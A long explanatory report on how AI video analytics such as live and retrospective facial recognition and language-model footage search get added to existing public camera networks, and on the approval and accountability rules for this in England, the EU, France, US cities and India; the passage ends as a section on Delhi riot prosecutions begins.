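# Oversight of AI Analytics Added to Existing Public Camera Networks

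## What changes when software is added to cameras already in place?

Video analytics is software that extracts information from camera footage, such as faces, number plates, objects, crowd density or behaviour. Police forces and local authorities in many countries already run networks of public cameras (CCTV), most of which they installed to watch live footage or review recordings after a crime. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) dates the practice in Britain to the 1960s, when the Metropolitan Police put temporary cameras in Trafalgar Square. Operators are now adding analytics to these networks. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the UK official who monitors public camera use, wrote that he expects facial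 recognition to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones.

### From the camera to the officer

In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist as they pass. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024) gives a detailed technical account of how this works. (OSAC is a US organisation of committees that develops standards for forensic science.) The steps are these:

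1. A camera sends a video stream to a computer, usually at 25 or 30 frames a second. The software needs only some of the frames: 5 to 8 a second at a turnstile, 15 to 20 for a fast-moving crowd in a station.
2. The software finds the faces in each frame. This is face detection, and it identifies nobody.
3. For each face the software computes a face template, the list of numbers by which it represents that face. Templates from one algorithm do not work in another, so a force that changes its algorithm has to make new ones from the original photographs, as the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) points out.
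4. The software compares the template with those of the watchlist, which is the set of face images that the live system searches for, and gives each pair a similarity score. Watchlists can run to thousands of people.
5. If a score is above the threshold, the system raises an alert. If none is, a system set up as OSAC recommends deletes the face image and the template at once.
6. A trained person looks at the face from the video beside the photograph from the watchlist, ideally with the whole frame to hand, and judges whether they show the same person.
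7. An officer decides whether to approach the person and confirm the identity by other means. In the UK an alert does not itself justify an arrest: the officer still has to form reasonable grounds, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*.

The result depends heavily on the watchlist. An old or blurred photograph makes a match less likely, and an outdated list may include people the police no longer want. For this reason, the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance tells forces to load the list no more than 24 hours before a deployment.

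The threshold is the similarity score above which the software reports a possible match, and whoever runs the system can change it. Lowering it helps the system find more of the people on the watchlist but also causes more false alerts, while raising it means some of those people may walk past without an alert.

Two rates describe how well a given threshold works. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people on the watchlist that return the right person. If ten people on the watchlist pass the camera and the system alerts for nine of them, the rate is 90%. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the watchlist that still return a possible match. If the system raises one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass and are not on the watchlist, the rate is 0.1%. The College of Policing gives both examples. UK police often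 call these rates the "true recognition rate" and the "false alert rate".

Even when the false positive rate is low, a large share of alerts can be false, because nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the watchlist. Suppose 10,000 people pass, ten of them on the watchlist, and the system performs at the two example rates. It raises nine correct alerts and about ten false ones. OSAC argues that the rates are still the right measure, since a count of alerts leaves out the thousands of times the system correctly did nothing. The rates are a fair test of the software, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which in this example is about half the time.

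### Other kinds of analytics

Retrospective facial recognition uses the same templates and scores as live recognition, but after the event. An investigator starts with a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person taken from CCTV or a phone, and the software compares it with a database. In the UK the database usually holds custody photographs of people the police have previously arrested. The Home Office reported in December 2025 that forces run over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. A live system scans everybody who walks past in order to find a few people, while a retrospective search scans no passers-by but compares the probe image with everyone in the database. Investigators using retrospective search also have time to check the result before they act on it.

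Number-plate reading is simpler. The software turns the characters on a plate into text and looks the text up in a list of vehicles, so a correctly read plate needs no judgement of resemblance. Crowd counting estimates how many people are in a space, or how tightly they are packed, without identifying anyone. Behaviour detection draws conclusions from how a person moves. The Home Office's example is software that runs on live CCTV at a known suicide spot and alerts a police station when a person repeatedly paces the area. Its example of object recognition is a search through hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a wanted man's jacket, by colour and style, to work out his route.

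The jacket search does much of what facial recognition does, but it doesn't analyse faces. It may therefore fall outside rules that apply only to biometric data. The Home Office asked the public whether its planned law should cover such tools.

### Three ways to add analytics

An operator can leave the cameras as they are and analyze their streams on a central server. Many facial recognition products are plug-ins for the video management software that control rooms already use to view and archive footage. According to OSAC, central processing makes it easy to manage one watchlist and add more cameras, but it requires heavy computing and slows the response in the street. *AI-Based FRT in Policing* (Madhukumar and Parthasarathy, 2025) reports that most CCTV cameras in India have no AI functions of their own, so police collect the footage by hand or access it over the internet before running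 facial recognition on it. The paper calls this slow and costly, and proposes cameras that do the analysis themselves.

Existing cameras are often badly placed for facial recognition, which typically needs 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes and a view from near the front. OSAC puts the best mounting height at about 1.8 to 2.4 metres, well below most existing street cameras. An adult's eyes are about 64 millimetres apart, so at 80 pixels between them, a two-megapixel camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip only about 1.5 metres across. The newest algorithms cope better with faces at an angle, but installing a server will not necessarily make all of a city's cameras usable for facial recognition. Analysing clothing, vehicles and crowds is less demanding, and a high, wide view may suit it well.

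Partly for this reason, police sometimes put up cameras specially. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the Metropolitan Police temporarily mounts cameras on lampposts, and staff monitor them remotely while officers wait nearby.

Analytics can also be built into the camera. Some models detect faces and compute templates inside the camera, so less data has to travel over the network. Manufacturers also offer detection of weapons, trespass or "aggressive behaviour", and buyers choose which functions to switch on. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that some British councils own cameras capable of facial recognition but have not used that function. These councils could start using it by changing the cameras' settings.

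In the third method, an investigator runs a search tool over recordings the network has already stored, which requires no change to the cameras or live streams. The operator's retention period, chosen with human viewers in mind, now also determines how far back the software can search.

### Searching footage by written description

Search tools of this kind have improved quickly because of vision-language models, which take in images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. Older software could look only for the categories it was trained to recognise, whereas a vision-language model lets users type a description of what to look for.

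The simplest method is to ask a model a yes-or-no question about one frame at a time. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models this way, with questions such as whether a frame showed an act of fighting, on frames sampled once a second from 950 surveillance videos of 13 kinds of crime and incident. Judged against 5,909 frames checked by eye, the most selective model flagged 25% of the frames that showed the activity and 6% of those that did not, while the least selective flagged 95% and 82%. The most selective model processed the footage in about 15% of its playing time, not counting the time an analyst needs to review what it flags. The method is poor at finding every relevant moment but more useful for deciding which recordings to open first, since the most selective model flagged at least one frame in two-thirds of the crime videos and almost never flagged anything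 in 50 ordinary ones.

Those four models were small and already old by 2026, so the results understate what is possible. *Thinking with Cameras* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 surveillance clips, asking which of ten kinds of event each clip showed. Low-cost commercial models from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance were right 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An open model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 46% as released and 76% after the researchers trained it on surveillance footage. They also trained it to pan and zoom towards whatever it needed to examine, but only in simulation, by moving a window within a wider recorded picture. It still made basic mistakes, such as missing falls or describing running as walking. Neither study tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

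Tracking something across cameras is harder than recognising it in one picture, and language models add the most to this task. *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts requests such as one for a black SUV that leaves camera 6 and reappears at cameras 7 and 9. A language model turns the request into a structured query, asks the user about anything unclear, and selects the recordings or live streams. Other programs then detect the vehicles and link the sightings. The researchers built the system from publicly released parts and trained none of them on the test footage.

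Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, did something similar for people, starting from a vague witness statement. Their language-model agent questions the witness and consults a map of walking times between cameras. If a witness saw the person in a warehouse and a few minutes later on the second floor, the agent can rule out everyone whose recorded movements do not fit. In tests with 1,273 people and 16 cameras, the best agent picked the right person in 88% of the tasks that depended on time and 76% of those that depended on place. Without the walking times, one agent's score on the time tasks fell from 81% to 31%. However, the witness was simulated and the agent worked from written labels of each person's clothing and appearance, so the experiment tested its reasoning, not its ability to read raw video.

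### Human and automated watching

A person can watch only a few screens at once and forgets most of what they show. In practice, nearly everyone who walked through a town centre was protected from CCTV because nobody was watching them in particular and finding them later would take somebody days. Software can check every face that the camera captures clearly enough, at any hour, and can link one sighting to the next. Nguyen and colleagues compared their system with people on 30 requests to find vehicles. Both made errors of about the same size in counting the targets, but the people took 5,268 seconds and the software took 948. The test was small and did not involve faces, but when a search takes about a sixth of the time and no staff, an operator can repeat it for much less serious reasons.

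OSAC is less concerned. It argues that nobody can identify or track a passer-by who is not on the watchlist, because a properly implemented live system deletes that person's face immediately. This is a good argument, but it covers only the live system. The operator can reverse the decision to delete faces immediately, and OSAC itself notes that the law may require the police to keep the video. Anyone with access to that video can run a retrospective search or a jacket search on it the next day.

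Adding analytics software is also cheaper and harder to notice than installing the cameras. Putting up a camera network takes public money, contracts and crews working in the street, and residents can notice and object. That work is already finished when the analytics are added. People can still see a police van with a camera on its roof and signs around it, but they can't see a new plug-in in a control room.

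The first of three problems is accountability, meaning whether an identifiable person or body has to approve a use, give reasons for it, and answer to somebody with the power to stop it. Even if a council had to vote on buying the cameras, someone may later turn on facial recognition by changing a setting, without another vote.

Error auditing means measuring how often a system is wrong in actual use, and tracing and correcting the mistakes. Human reviewers can reject false alerts, but they can't catch wanted people the system misses, because a miss produces no alert to review. To estimate those misses, police have to add volunteers to the watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many the system finds. Measuring the rate of false alerts requires a sample of thousands or tens of thousands of passers-by.

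Scope creep is the use of a system for purposes, people or places beyond those it was approved for. When people watched the cameras, a new purpose usually required more staff or more cameras, and the expense limited scope creep. With software, it may only require adding a name to the watchlist or ticking a box in a menu. In the experiment by Cavasin and colleagues, looking for shoplifters instead of fights required only a change in the wording of the question.

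## Who approves the change?

A council or police force that adds analytics to its cameras has to find money, pick a supplier and do some paperwork. At six points along the way, somebody could decide whether the public should be subject to the software at all, and an upgrade can slip past each of them:

1. Councillors or senior officials approve a budget. If the old cameras are worn out, the upgrade can go through as maintenance.
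2. Staff write a tender, the document that invites suppliers to bid. Facial recognition may come bundled with a camera that the council wanted for other reasons.
3. Officials write an impact assessment, a study of the system's effects on privacy, equality or other rights before deployment. They may rely on the one they wrote for the original cameras.
4. The council consults residents. It may ask them if they want safer streets without asking if they want software to scan their faces.
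5. An administrator switches on a function, which takes a login and no meeting.
6. The operator agrees to share data with the police. An agreement that both sides had in mind for recordings may turn out to cover live feeds or watchlists too.

### Preston and North Tyneside

In August 2026, Liberty Investigates reported, based on freedom of information requests, that Preston had facial recognition enabled on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193. Neither council had consulted the public beforehand.

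The two councils use facial recognition very differently. North Tyneside runs watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, where the council wants to reduce anti-social behaviour. Preston said it had only one watchlist, which lists people banned from the town hall and runs on an internal camera. It later said the camera is in its One Stop Shop, where residents get help with welfare and benefits. On Preston's account, nearly all of its 130 cameras have facial recognition enabled but no watchlist. That is much less intrusive than North Tyneside's use, although Preston could remove most of the difference by loading a list of photographs. Lancashire Police can already view Preston's live feeds during an investigation.

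North Tyneside Council's own publications show what happened at several of the six points. Its announcement of the new cameras put the initial cost of rolling out more than 200 of them at around £300,000. The council said this was less than the price of replacing the old system, which was near the end of its life, so the upgrade would have appeared in the budget as a saving. The announcement describes searches for a suspect or vehicle by description and alerts when large groups gather, but does not mention facial recognition. It also lists two privacy measures, which are zones that block out private homes and an option to blur faces during live monitoring.

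North Tyneside Council's bulletin *2 April 2026* (2026) lists the AI cameras under "We did", in response to a request under "You said" to improve community safety and reduce anti-social behaviour. Residents may well have made that request, but a general wish for safety is weak evidence that they would accept live face matching outside their flats.

North Tyneside Council did disclose the technology in its *CCTV privacy notice*, so it is unfair to call the system secret. The notice lists facial recognition and biometric data among the information the council collects, and cites "substantial public interest" as the legal basis, including the prevention and detection of unlawful acts. But a privacy notice only informs people, and few residents will read one to find out what a camera does. Helen Bell, a Green councillor in the borough, told Liberty Investigates that residents might be surprised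 to learn of the cameras and that the council had not been clear about what they were.

Preston and North Tyneside councils each told Liberty Investigates that their use of facial recognition complies with the law and has appropriate governance. Preston says the technology helps it deter and detect crime, violence and anti-social behaviour and protects council premises, staff and visitors, and that it does not use the technology to track children. North Tyneside also uses its cameras to search for vulnerable people. Neither reply, as published, names the person or committee that approved facial recognition.

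Other councils seem unsure whether they use facial recognition. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they did, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for switching on a function when the council gives conflicting answers about whether it is on.

Hammersmith and Fulham in London made its decision more publicly. Its cabinet, the small group of councillors who run the council, approved more than £3 million to add facial recognition and other AI to a network of over 2,000 cameras, according to BBC's *Council to introduce facial recognition CCTV*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected to the plan. In August 2026, almost a year after the announcement, the council told Liberty Investigates that the facial recognition cameras were still not operational. A budget vote like this at least gives opponents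 a specific, dated decision to challenge. It happened because the project was expensive and the council announced its purpose, and a cheaper upgrade might not have attracted the same attention.

### What binds councils in England and Wales

Councils in England and Wales must have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, a set of 12 principles issued under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and must give clear reasons if they depart from it. The official guide for local authorities, *Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2026), lists as a misuse "switching on" recognition technology on existing cameras without an operational requirement (a document that sets out what a system is for and what it must be able to do) or a data protection impact assessment. It also tells councils to ask whether they have published the impact assessment, whether they put up extra signs when they activate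 facial recognition, and whether they have used a system for anything beyond its original purpose.

On paper, therefore, a software upgrade does trigger a fresh review. Gloucestershire County Council interprets the duty this way, applying the Code whenever it extends the functions or purposes of an existing system. But the council that wants the upgrade also writes the assessment. Under the guide, the operational requirement should cover "public approval", but the guide does not call for a vote of councillors or specify how a council should obtain approval. It describes the role of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner as encouraging compliance, reviewing operations and giving advice, which does not include a power to refuse permission.

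A council can set itself a stricter rule. In Wales, Carmarthenshire County Council's *Corporate CCTV Policy* (2026) forbids AI analytics and facial recognition in the council's CCTV for now. Before anyone can deploy them, the council must complete an impact assessment and an ethical review and get formal approval from its senior information risk owner, the officer accountable for how it handles information. The policy covers systems "capable of" biometric identification, behavioural analysis or automated decision-making, which includes a camera that arrives with its face-matching function switched off. If North Tyneside had worked under the same policy, someone would have had to approve that function specifically.

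Carmarthenshire's safeguard is still internal. The officer who approves the system works for the council, the policy's AI section doesn't require public consultation, and the council can rewrite the policy. The safeguard's advantage over the Code is that AI analytics are off by default, so inaction or confusion leaves the cameras as they were.

The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils in England and Wales, wants firmer national rules. In 2026, members of its safer and stronger communities committee raised concerns about privacy and unequal effects. They proposed guidance encouraging councillors to consult communities on surveillance, especially where they are trialling AI or facial recognition. In its response to the Home Office consultation, the LGA supported a single legal framework for police use, with independent authorisation for high-risk deployments such as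 those at protests or in schools. It also wanted the framework to cover searches by clothing and belongings, partly because software might confuse young people who follow the same fashions.

The LGA favours a clear focus on law enforcement in that framework, but warns that a law limited to law enforcement bodies would leave councils and private companies free not to comply, which could undermine public confidence. It adds that councils would need extra funding to meet new rules. This matters for North Tyneside, whose cameras belong to a council, because the government's planned statute is aimed at law enforcement. *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026) reports that by September 2026 councils across England were calling for more regulation while the sector's use of the technology grew.

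### The EU: approval for each live search

The EU's AI Act bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that the ban does not cover selling such systems or putting them into service. A city can therefore own cameras with the function built in, and the police break the law only when they use it.

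The age of the cameras therefore doesn't matter. If police connect live face matching to a network from 2005, the ban applies as it would to new equipment. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing mobile facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people.

There are three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to the European Commission guidelines described in Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the exceptions don't cover shoplifting or setting up cameras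 at a busy festival to check for criminals in the crowd.

Even then, police cannot simply rely on an exception. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the steps:

1. The member state passes a law that permits the use and names the crimes and the approving authority.
2. The police complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database.
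3. A court or an independent administrative authority authorises the particular use, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start first, but must apply within 24 hours.
4. The police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

The third step is the strongest check in any of the systems compared here because the authority's decision is binding and covers each use, as *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* explicitly states. A police force cannot get permission for the software once and then widen the search at its own discretion.

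The ban has a large gap, though, because it covers only police and those acting on their behalf. Other bodies that use live recognition to detect crime for their own purposes fall under the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems. The two English councils are not subject to EU law, but if they were, the ban would probably apply to North Tyneside and not to Preston. North Tyneside's watchlist contains people whom the police asked it to look for, and the anti-social behaviour it targets would rarely meet the four-year test. Preston appears to be acting for itself in listing people banned from the town hall.

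The ban also doesn't cover retrospective searches. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that member states may restrict or ban these searches, which have their own procedural rules. EDRi expected those rules to apply from around mid-2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, postponed the main requirements for high-risk biometric systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

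Under the amendment, a system already on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The grace period applies to the type and model, so once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones without extra obligations. A city could install such a product in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

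If the supplier substantially redesigns its face-matching software after December 2027, the full requirements apply at once. But if an administrator switches on a function already in the product, the design has arguably not changed, and the grace period would continue. This is the same weak point as in England. Data protection law partly covers the gap in the meantime, because EU rules allow police to process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and national law authorises it.

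The biometric entries on the Act's high-risk list are remote identification, sorting people into categories by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. Counting a crowd or looking for an abandoned bag doesn't fall under any of these entries.

### France: a permit for the software

France passed a law for this other kind of analytics. Article 10 of its act of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed algorithmic video surveillance as an experiment until 31 March 2025. The software could analyse footage from existing cameras and from drones, but the act prohibited facial recognition and any other biometric identification. A decree limited the software to detecting eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, dangerous crowd density, fires, falls and people entering a closed area.

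In France, an operator that already had permission for its cameras needed separate approval to add AI analytics, even when the upgrade involved no faces and no new cameras. This approval was a reasoned order from the prefect, the state's representative in each département, or in Paris from the prefect of police. The prefect could grant it only for sporting, recreational or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious danger to people, and only for a limited area and period.

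The act also required an evaluation, which the government assigned to a committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The committee's report, delivered in January 2025, found that performance varied widely with the task, the site and the camera position. The software did fairly well at detecting people in closed areas and poorly at spotting abandoned objects, while its results for crowd density depended on the site. These findings supported keeping some functions and dropping others.

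In spring 2025, Parliament instead tried to extend the whole experiment to March 2027 through a transport security bill, but on 24 April the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then put an extension to the end of 2027 into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The permission in the 2023 act had lapsed by then, so the lawfulness of any use in late 2026 depends on that later legislation. The expiry date forced ministers to ask Parliament again, which no English council has to do, but such a date does not guarantee that a government will act on an evaluation.

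### US cities: a vote on new uses

The United States has no national equivalent, but more than twenty cities and counties have passed ordinances that require elected representatives to approve surveillance technology. Many follow a model bill promoted by the American Civil Liberties Union. Oakland's 2018 ordinance is among the most thorough. It counts software as surveillance technology in its own right. A department needs the city council's approval to acquire a new tool, to use an approved one for a new purpose or in a new way or place, or to agree to share a tool's use with an outside body. A privacy commission of residents examines each proposal first.

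Under those terms, switching on facial recognition in an existing camera would need a vote even if it cost nothing. Oakland has also banned its departments from using facial recognition, so in practice the rule matters more for other analytics. The ordinance covers the purchase, the change of use and the sharing agreement, three of the points at which an upgrade in England can go unnoticed. It still relies on staff to recognise that a supplier's routine update has created a new use and to bring it to the council.

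Voters and councils can also weaken such rules. San Francisco passed a similar ordinance in 2019, but in March 2024 its voters approved Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. The city's elected supervisors can still reject the policy, but by then they would be taking away a tool that officers already use, which is politically harder than declining to buy it.

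Local control was still spreading in late 2026. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a surveillance news digest, lists a unanimous vote by aldermen in Milford, Connecticut, to require approval for expansions of surveillance. It also links to reports that at least ten local governments had moved since the summer to curb or drop cameras from Flock Safety, which sells number-plate readers, and that voters in League City, Texas, had rejected the cameras. Most American cities have no such ordinance, so an upgrade there needs only whatever approval ordinary purchasing rules require.

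## What holds police to account in India?

Indian police forces mostly decide for themselves when to use facial recognition. No statute regulates the technology, and, unlike in the EU, police do not need a court or other outside authority to approve a search in advance. *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*, by The Reporters' Collective, quotes Apar Gupta, the lawyer who founded the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF): "No such protection exists in India." People can object only afterwards, by requesting records under the Right to Information Act or going to court. These requests and lawsuits have revealed useful facts, but none appears to have led to a ruling on whether police may scan faces in public.

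### The systems

Most of the working cameras in Delhi's network are older ones. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Shri Amit Shah addresses the 79th Raising Day ceremony of Delhi Police* (2026), by February the police had connected more than 15,000 existing cameras to a new command centre, and 2,100 of 10,000 planned new cameras were live. The News Minute's *Explained* cites an IFF figure of about 25,000 for the whole network. That is roughly the existing cameras plus all the planned ones, so it may include some that were not yet working at the launch, when the total was nearer 17,000. Some of the cameras belong to the Delhi Metro and Indian Railways. The analytics include face detection, number-plate reading, hand gesture recognition and crowd density, but the ministry's announcement does not give the number of older cameras that run each function.

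Delhi Police report to the national Home Ministry, not the city's elected government, so residents can't use a city election to change how the police use the cameras.

Residents also do not know how many faces the software searches for. In 2025 a senior officer told The Economic Times that the cameras would check faces against a database of over 20,000 known criminals. Press reports on security for Independence Day that August gave about 300,000 records, and the trade publication Biometric Update later gave about 350,000. The figures could describe different things, such as a short watchlist for live use and a full archive for retrospective searches, but the police have not publicly explained the difference. Each extra record adds another chance of a false match. Who is in the database also matters. In 2019 The Indian Express found that Delhi Police kept three sets of faces, one of them made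 up of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" taken from protest footage.

Hyderabad, in the southern state of Telangana, has far more cameras. Officials installed 5,000 after two bombings in 2013, and by 2022 there were nearly 700,000 in and around the city, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2022). Police in a 20-storey command centre can call up the cameras near a reported crime, open a database of mugshots and run facial recognition on the footage to look for known criminals.

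Railways also use facial recognition. The Spanish company Herta supplies it to many Indian stations and temples. Aggarwal, a reporter on the Reporters' Collective investigation, writes that people in Howrah, Delhi, Mumbai and other cities commonly see signs about 24-hour camera surveillance. The authorities do not disclose which databases the software searches, where they store the data or who can see it. A former senior researcher at Herta told the Reporters' Collective that data from the company's early Indian deployments was central to fixing the algorithm's poor performance on non-white faces. If so, Indian travellers helped improve a commercial product, most of them probably without knowing it.

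*Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India*, by the Delhi digital rights organisation SFLC.in, reports that the police's AI cameras generated over 800,000 alerts during Pune's Ganesh festival in 2025, and that police flagged around 250 people for criminal records or suspicious activity. That is about one person for every 3,200 alerts. It isn't an error rate, because the alerts may include crowd warnings and other events unrelated to identity. The published totals don't separate those alerts from face matches, so nobody outside the police can work out how many faces the software wrongly matched.

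### The data protection Act

India enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023 and left the government to decide when each part would begin. A commencement notification of November 2025, issued alongside the detailed rules, set three stages:

| Start | What begins | Effect for someone whose face the police scan |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, rule-making powers and an amendment to the Right to Information Act | The law provides for a regulator, but most of its powers to investigate and fine have not begun |
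| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people give and withdraw consent | None in practice |
| May 2027 | Duties of organisations, rights to see, correct and erase data, the exemptions, and most enforcement | New rights on paper, most of which the exemptions remove for policing |

On this timetable, the duties have not started as of December 2026, so Delhi Police don't yet need an exemption from them. Older rules on sensitive data cover biometrics, but they apply to companies and not to the police.

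The Act's main exemptions, in Section 17, will matter from May 2027. When an organisation processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence, the rules on notice and consent do not apply, and people lose their rights to see, correct or erase the data. The organisation must still keep the data secure. The central government can also exempt a named state agency from the whole Act on grounds such as national security or public order. State bodies also have no duty under the Act to erase data they no longer need.

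BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* concludes that someone whose face the police scanned at a demonstration cannot get the scan deleted. That seems right, at least under this Act.

Exempting the police from consent requirements is reasonable, because a detective can't ask a suspect's permission to look at a recording. EU law doesn't require consent either, but it allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. India exempts the police from most of the general Act and has no comparable safeguard in its place.

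### Could the police order pass the Puttaswamy test?

The constitution provides the stronger protection. In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. The state may restrict it only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, which includes using the least restrictive means available.

Delhi's legal basis is an internal order the police issued on 9 June 2022, which the Home Ministry confirmed in 2025 in answer to a question from MP Saket Gokhale. According to Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*, the ministry described the order as covering "suspected individuals or known criminals". BOOM describes it more narrowly, as permission to trace missing children, identify unclaimed bodies and investigate serious crime. At a protest, the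 ministry's description would let police search the crowd for anyone with a record, while BOOM's would require them to be investigating a serious crime or looking for a missing child.

A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), is asking the Supreme Court to declare such searches unlawful. In *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, Rahim (2026) argues that an executive order is not a "law" in the Puttaswamy sense because no legislature enacted it. He also argues that the closest statute, the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022, does not authorize the searches. It lets police take measurements from people who have been convicted or arrested, and from a few other groups under court or detention orders, but gives them no power over people attending a lawful assembly.

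The police could reply that they already have general powers to prevent crime, and that looking for wanted people is an ordinary use of them. SFLC.in answers that those general laws do not provide for continuous, automated or biometric surveillance. The police could also reply that they lawfully hold the photographs in their database. They told the Supreme Court that these biometrics are available, in line with statute, through the National Crime Records Bureau, which runs India's central police databases. This may well be true, but it justifies only the use of the stored photographs. To find a person with a record, the software also has to compute a face template for everyone else who passes, and the 2022 Act does not cover them.

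In *Malak Singh v State of Punjab and Haryana* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted discreet police surveillance of habitual offenders, but not arbitrary surveillance or surveillance of people outside the recognised categories. Police could cite the case to defend a watchlist of repeat offenders, but it would offer much less support for scanning a whole crowd.

The second requirement is easier to meet, since preventing violence and finding fugitives are plainly legitimate aims. On proportionality, Rahim points out that police at the protest he is suing over already had barricades, entry checks, riot police and ordinary video. Police could answer that none of these would pick out a wanted murderer in a crowd of thousands. That is a fair argument for a short, targeted watchlist, but a weaker one for searching for anyone with a serious past case, with no published limit on how long police keep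 the footage.

The order would therefore probably fail at the first step, although a court inclined to help the police could find enough authority in their general powers. Parliament could fix that by passing a statute. The police would still have to show that each use was necessary, and the order does little to help them because officials and journalists describe its scope so differently.

### What the right to information has produced

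The Right to Information Act, which lets people request records from public bodies, has been the most productive route for holding police to account. According to IFF, replies obtained under the Act show that Delhi Police did no privacy assessment before introducing facial recognition. The group says nobody has done one for the Safe City Project either.

In a reply of 25 July 2022, Delhi Police disclosed that they treat a similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. IFF, which published the reply, said that police treated lower scores as false positives that needed further corroborating evidence, so a low score did not necessarily clear the person. According to Rahim, the police also said in the reply that the system was generally restricted to missing persons, dead bodies and "heinous" cases, the Indian legal term for the gravest crimes.

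Each algorithm has its own scale, so an 80% score can be strong evidence in one product and weak in another. It does not mean there is an 80% chance of having the right person. To interpret the score, a court would need to know how often the software gives two different people a score of 80% on photographs like those in the case. The disclosed reply doesn't include that figure. Rahim calls the threshold arbitrary and scientifically unvalidated.

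The records also show that by August 2022 the police had used the technology to identify suspects in the 2020 Delhi riots, clashes at the Red Fort during the 2021 farmers' protest and riots in the Jahangirpuri area, as The Indian Express (2022) reported. These disclosures gave later petitioners much of their evidence, but did not oblige the police to stop using the software, test it or write the missing assessment.

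The data protection Act has also narrowed this route. Its amendment to the Right to Information Act, in force since November 2025, removed a requirement that officials release personal information when a larger public interest justified it. The Right to Information Act still has a general public-interest override. Requests about thresholds and assessments should be largely unaffected, but officials now have a simpler reason to refuse requests that name an officer or a suspect. The amendment has slightly weakened citizens' position against the police, and so far it has affected that position more than any other part of the data protection Act.

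### Masood's case in Telangana

During a partial lockdown in Hyderabad in 2021, police stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, asked him to remove his mask and photographed him with a tablet. They gave no reason and ignored his objections, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*. He challenged the state's use of facial recognition as unconstitutional, and in January 2022 the Telangana High Court asked the state and its police to respond, Bar and Bench reported. Context described the case, *S.Q. Masood v State of Telangana*, as a test case for the whole country.

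C.V. Anand, then Hyderabad's police commissioner, replied that the facial recognition system was entirely legal. He said officers compare a person's face with a database when the person is moving suspiciously or they suspect the person of an offence. *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it* (Jha, 2023) quotes the police as saying that they "in no way" use it "covertly and non-consensually". Anand also called it a standalone tool for preventing crime and finding suspects and missing people, according to MediaNama (2023).

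The word "standalone" seems to conflict with the Associated Press report, which describes a command centre where the software could scan CCTV footage. It might mean only that the database is not connected to other government records. A hearing could settle this by requiring the police to explain how the database, software and cameras work together.

Almost five years after the court asked for a response, it does not appear to have issued a judgment, so the case has set no rule for Hyderabad or anywhere else. The case did lead the police to explain their legal position in a sworn statement, but they could keep using the system in the meantime.

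### The Delhi riot prosecutions

A criminal trial should be a good place to examine a face match, because the prosecution has to prove identity and the defence can question the evidence. The cases from the February 2020 riots in north-east Delhi show how long a defendant may have to wait to challenge it.

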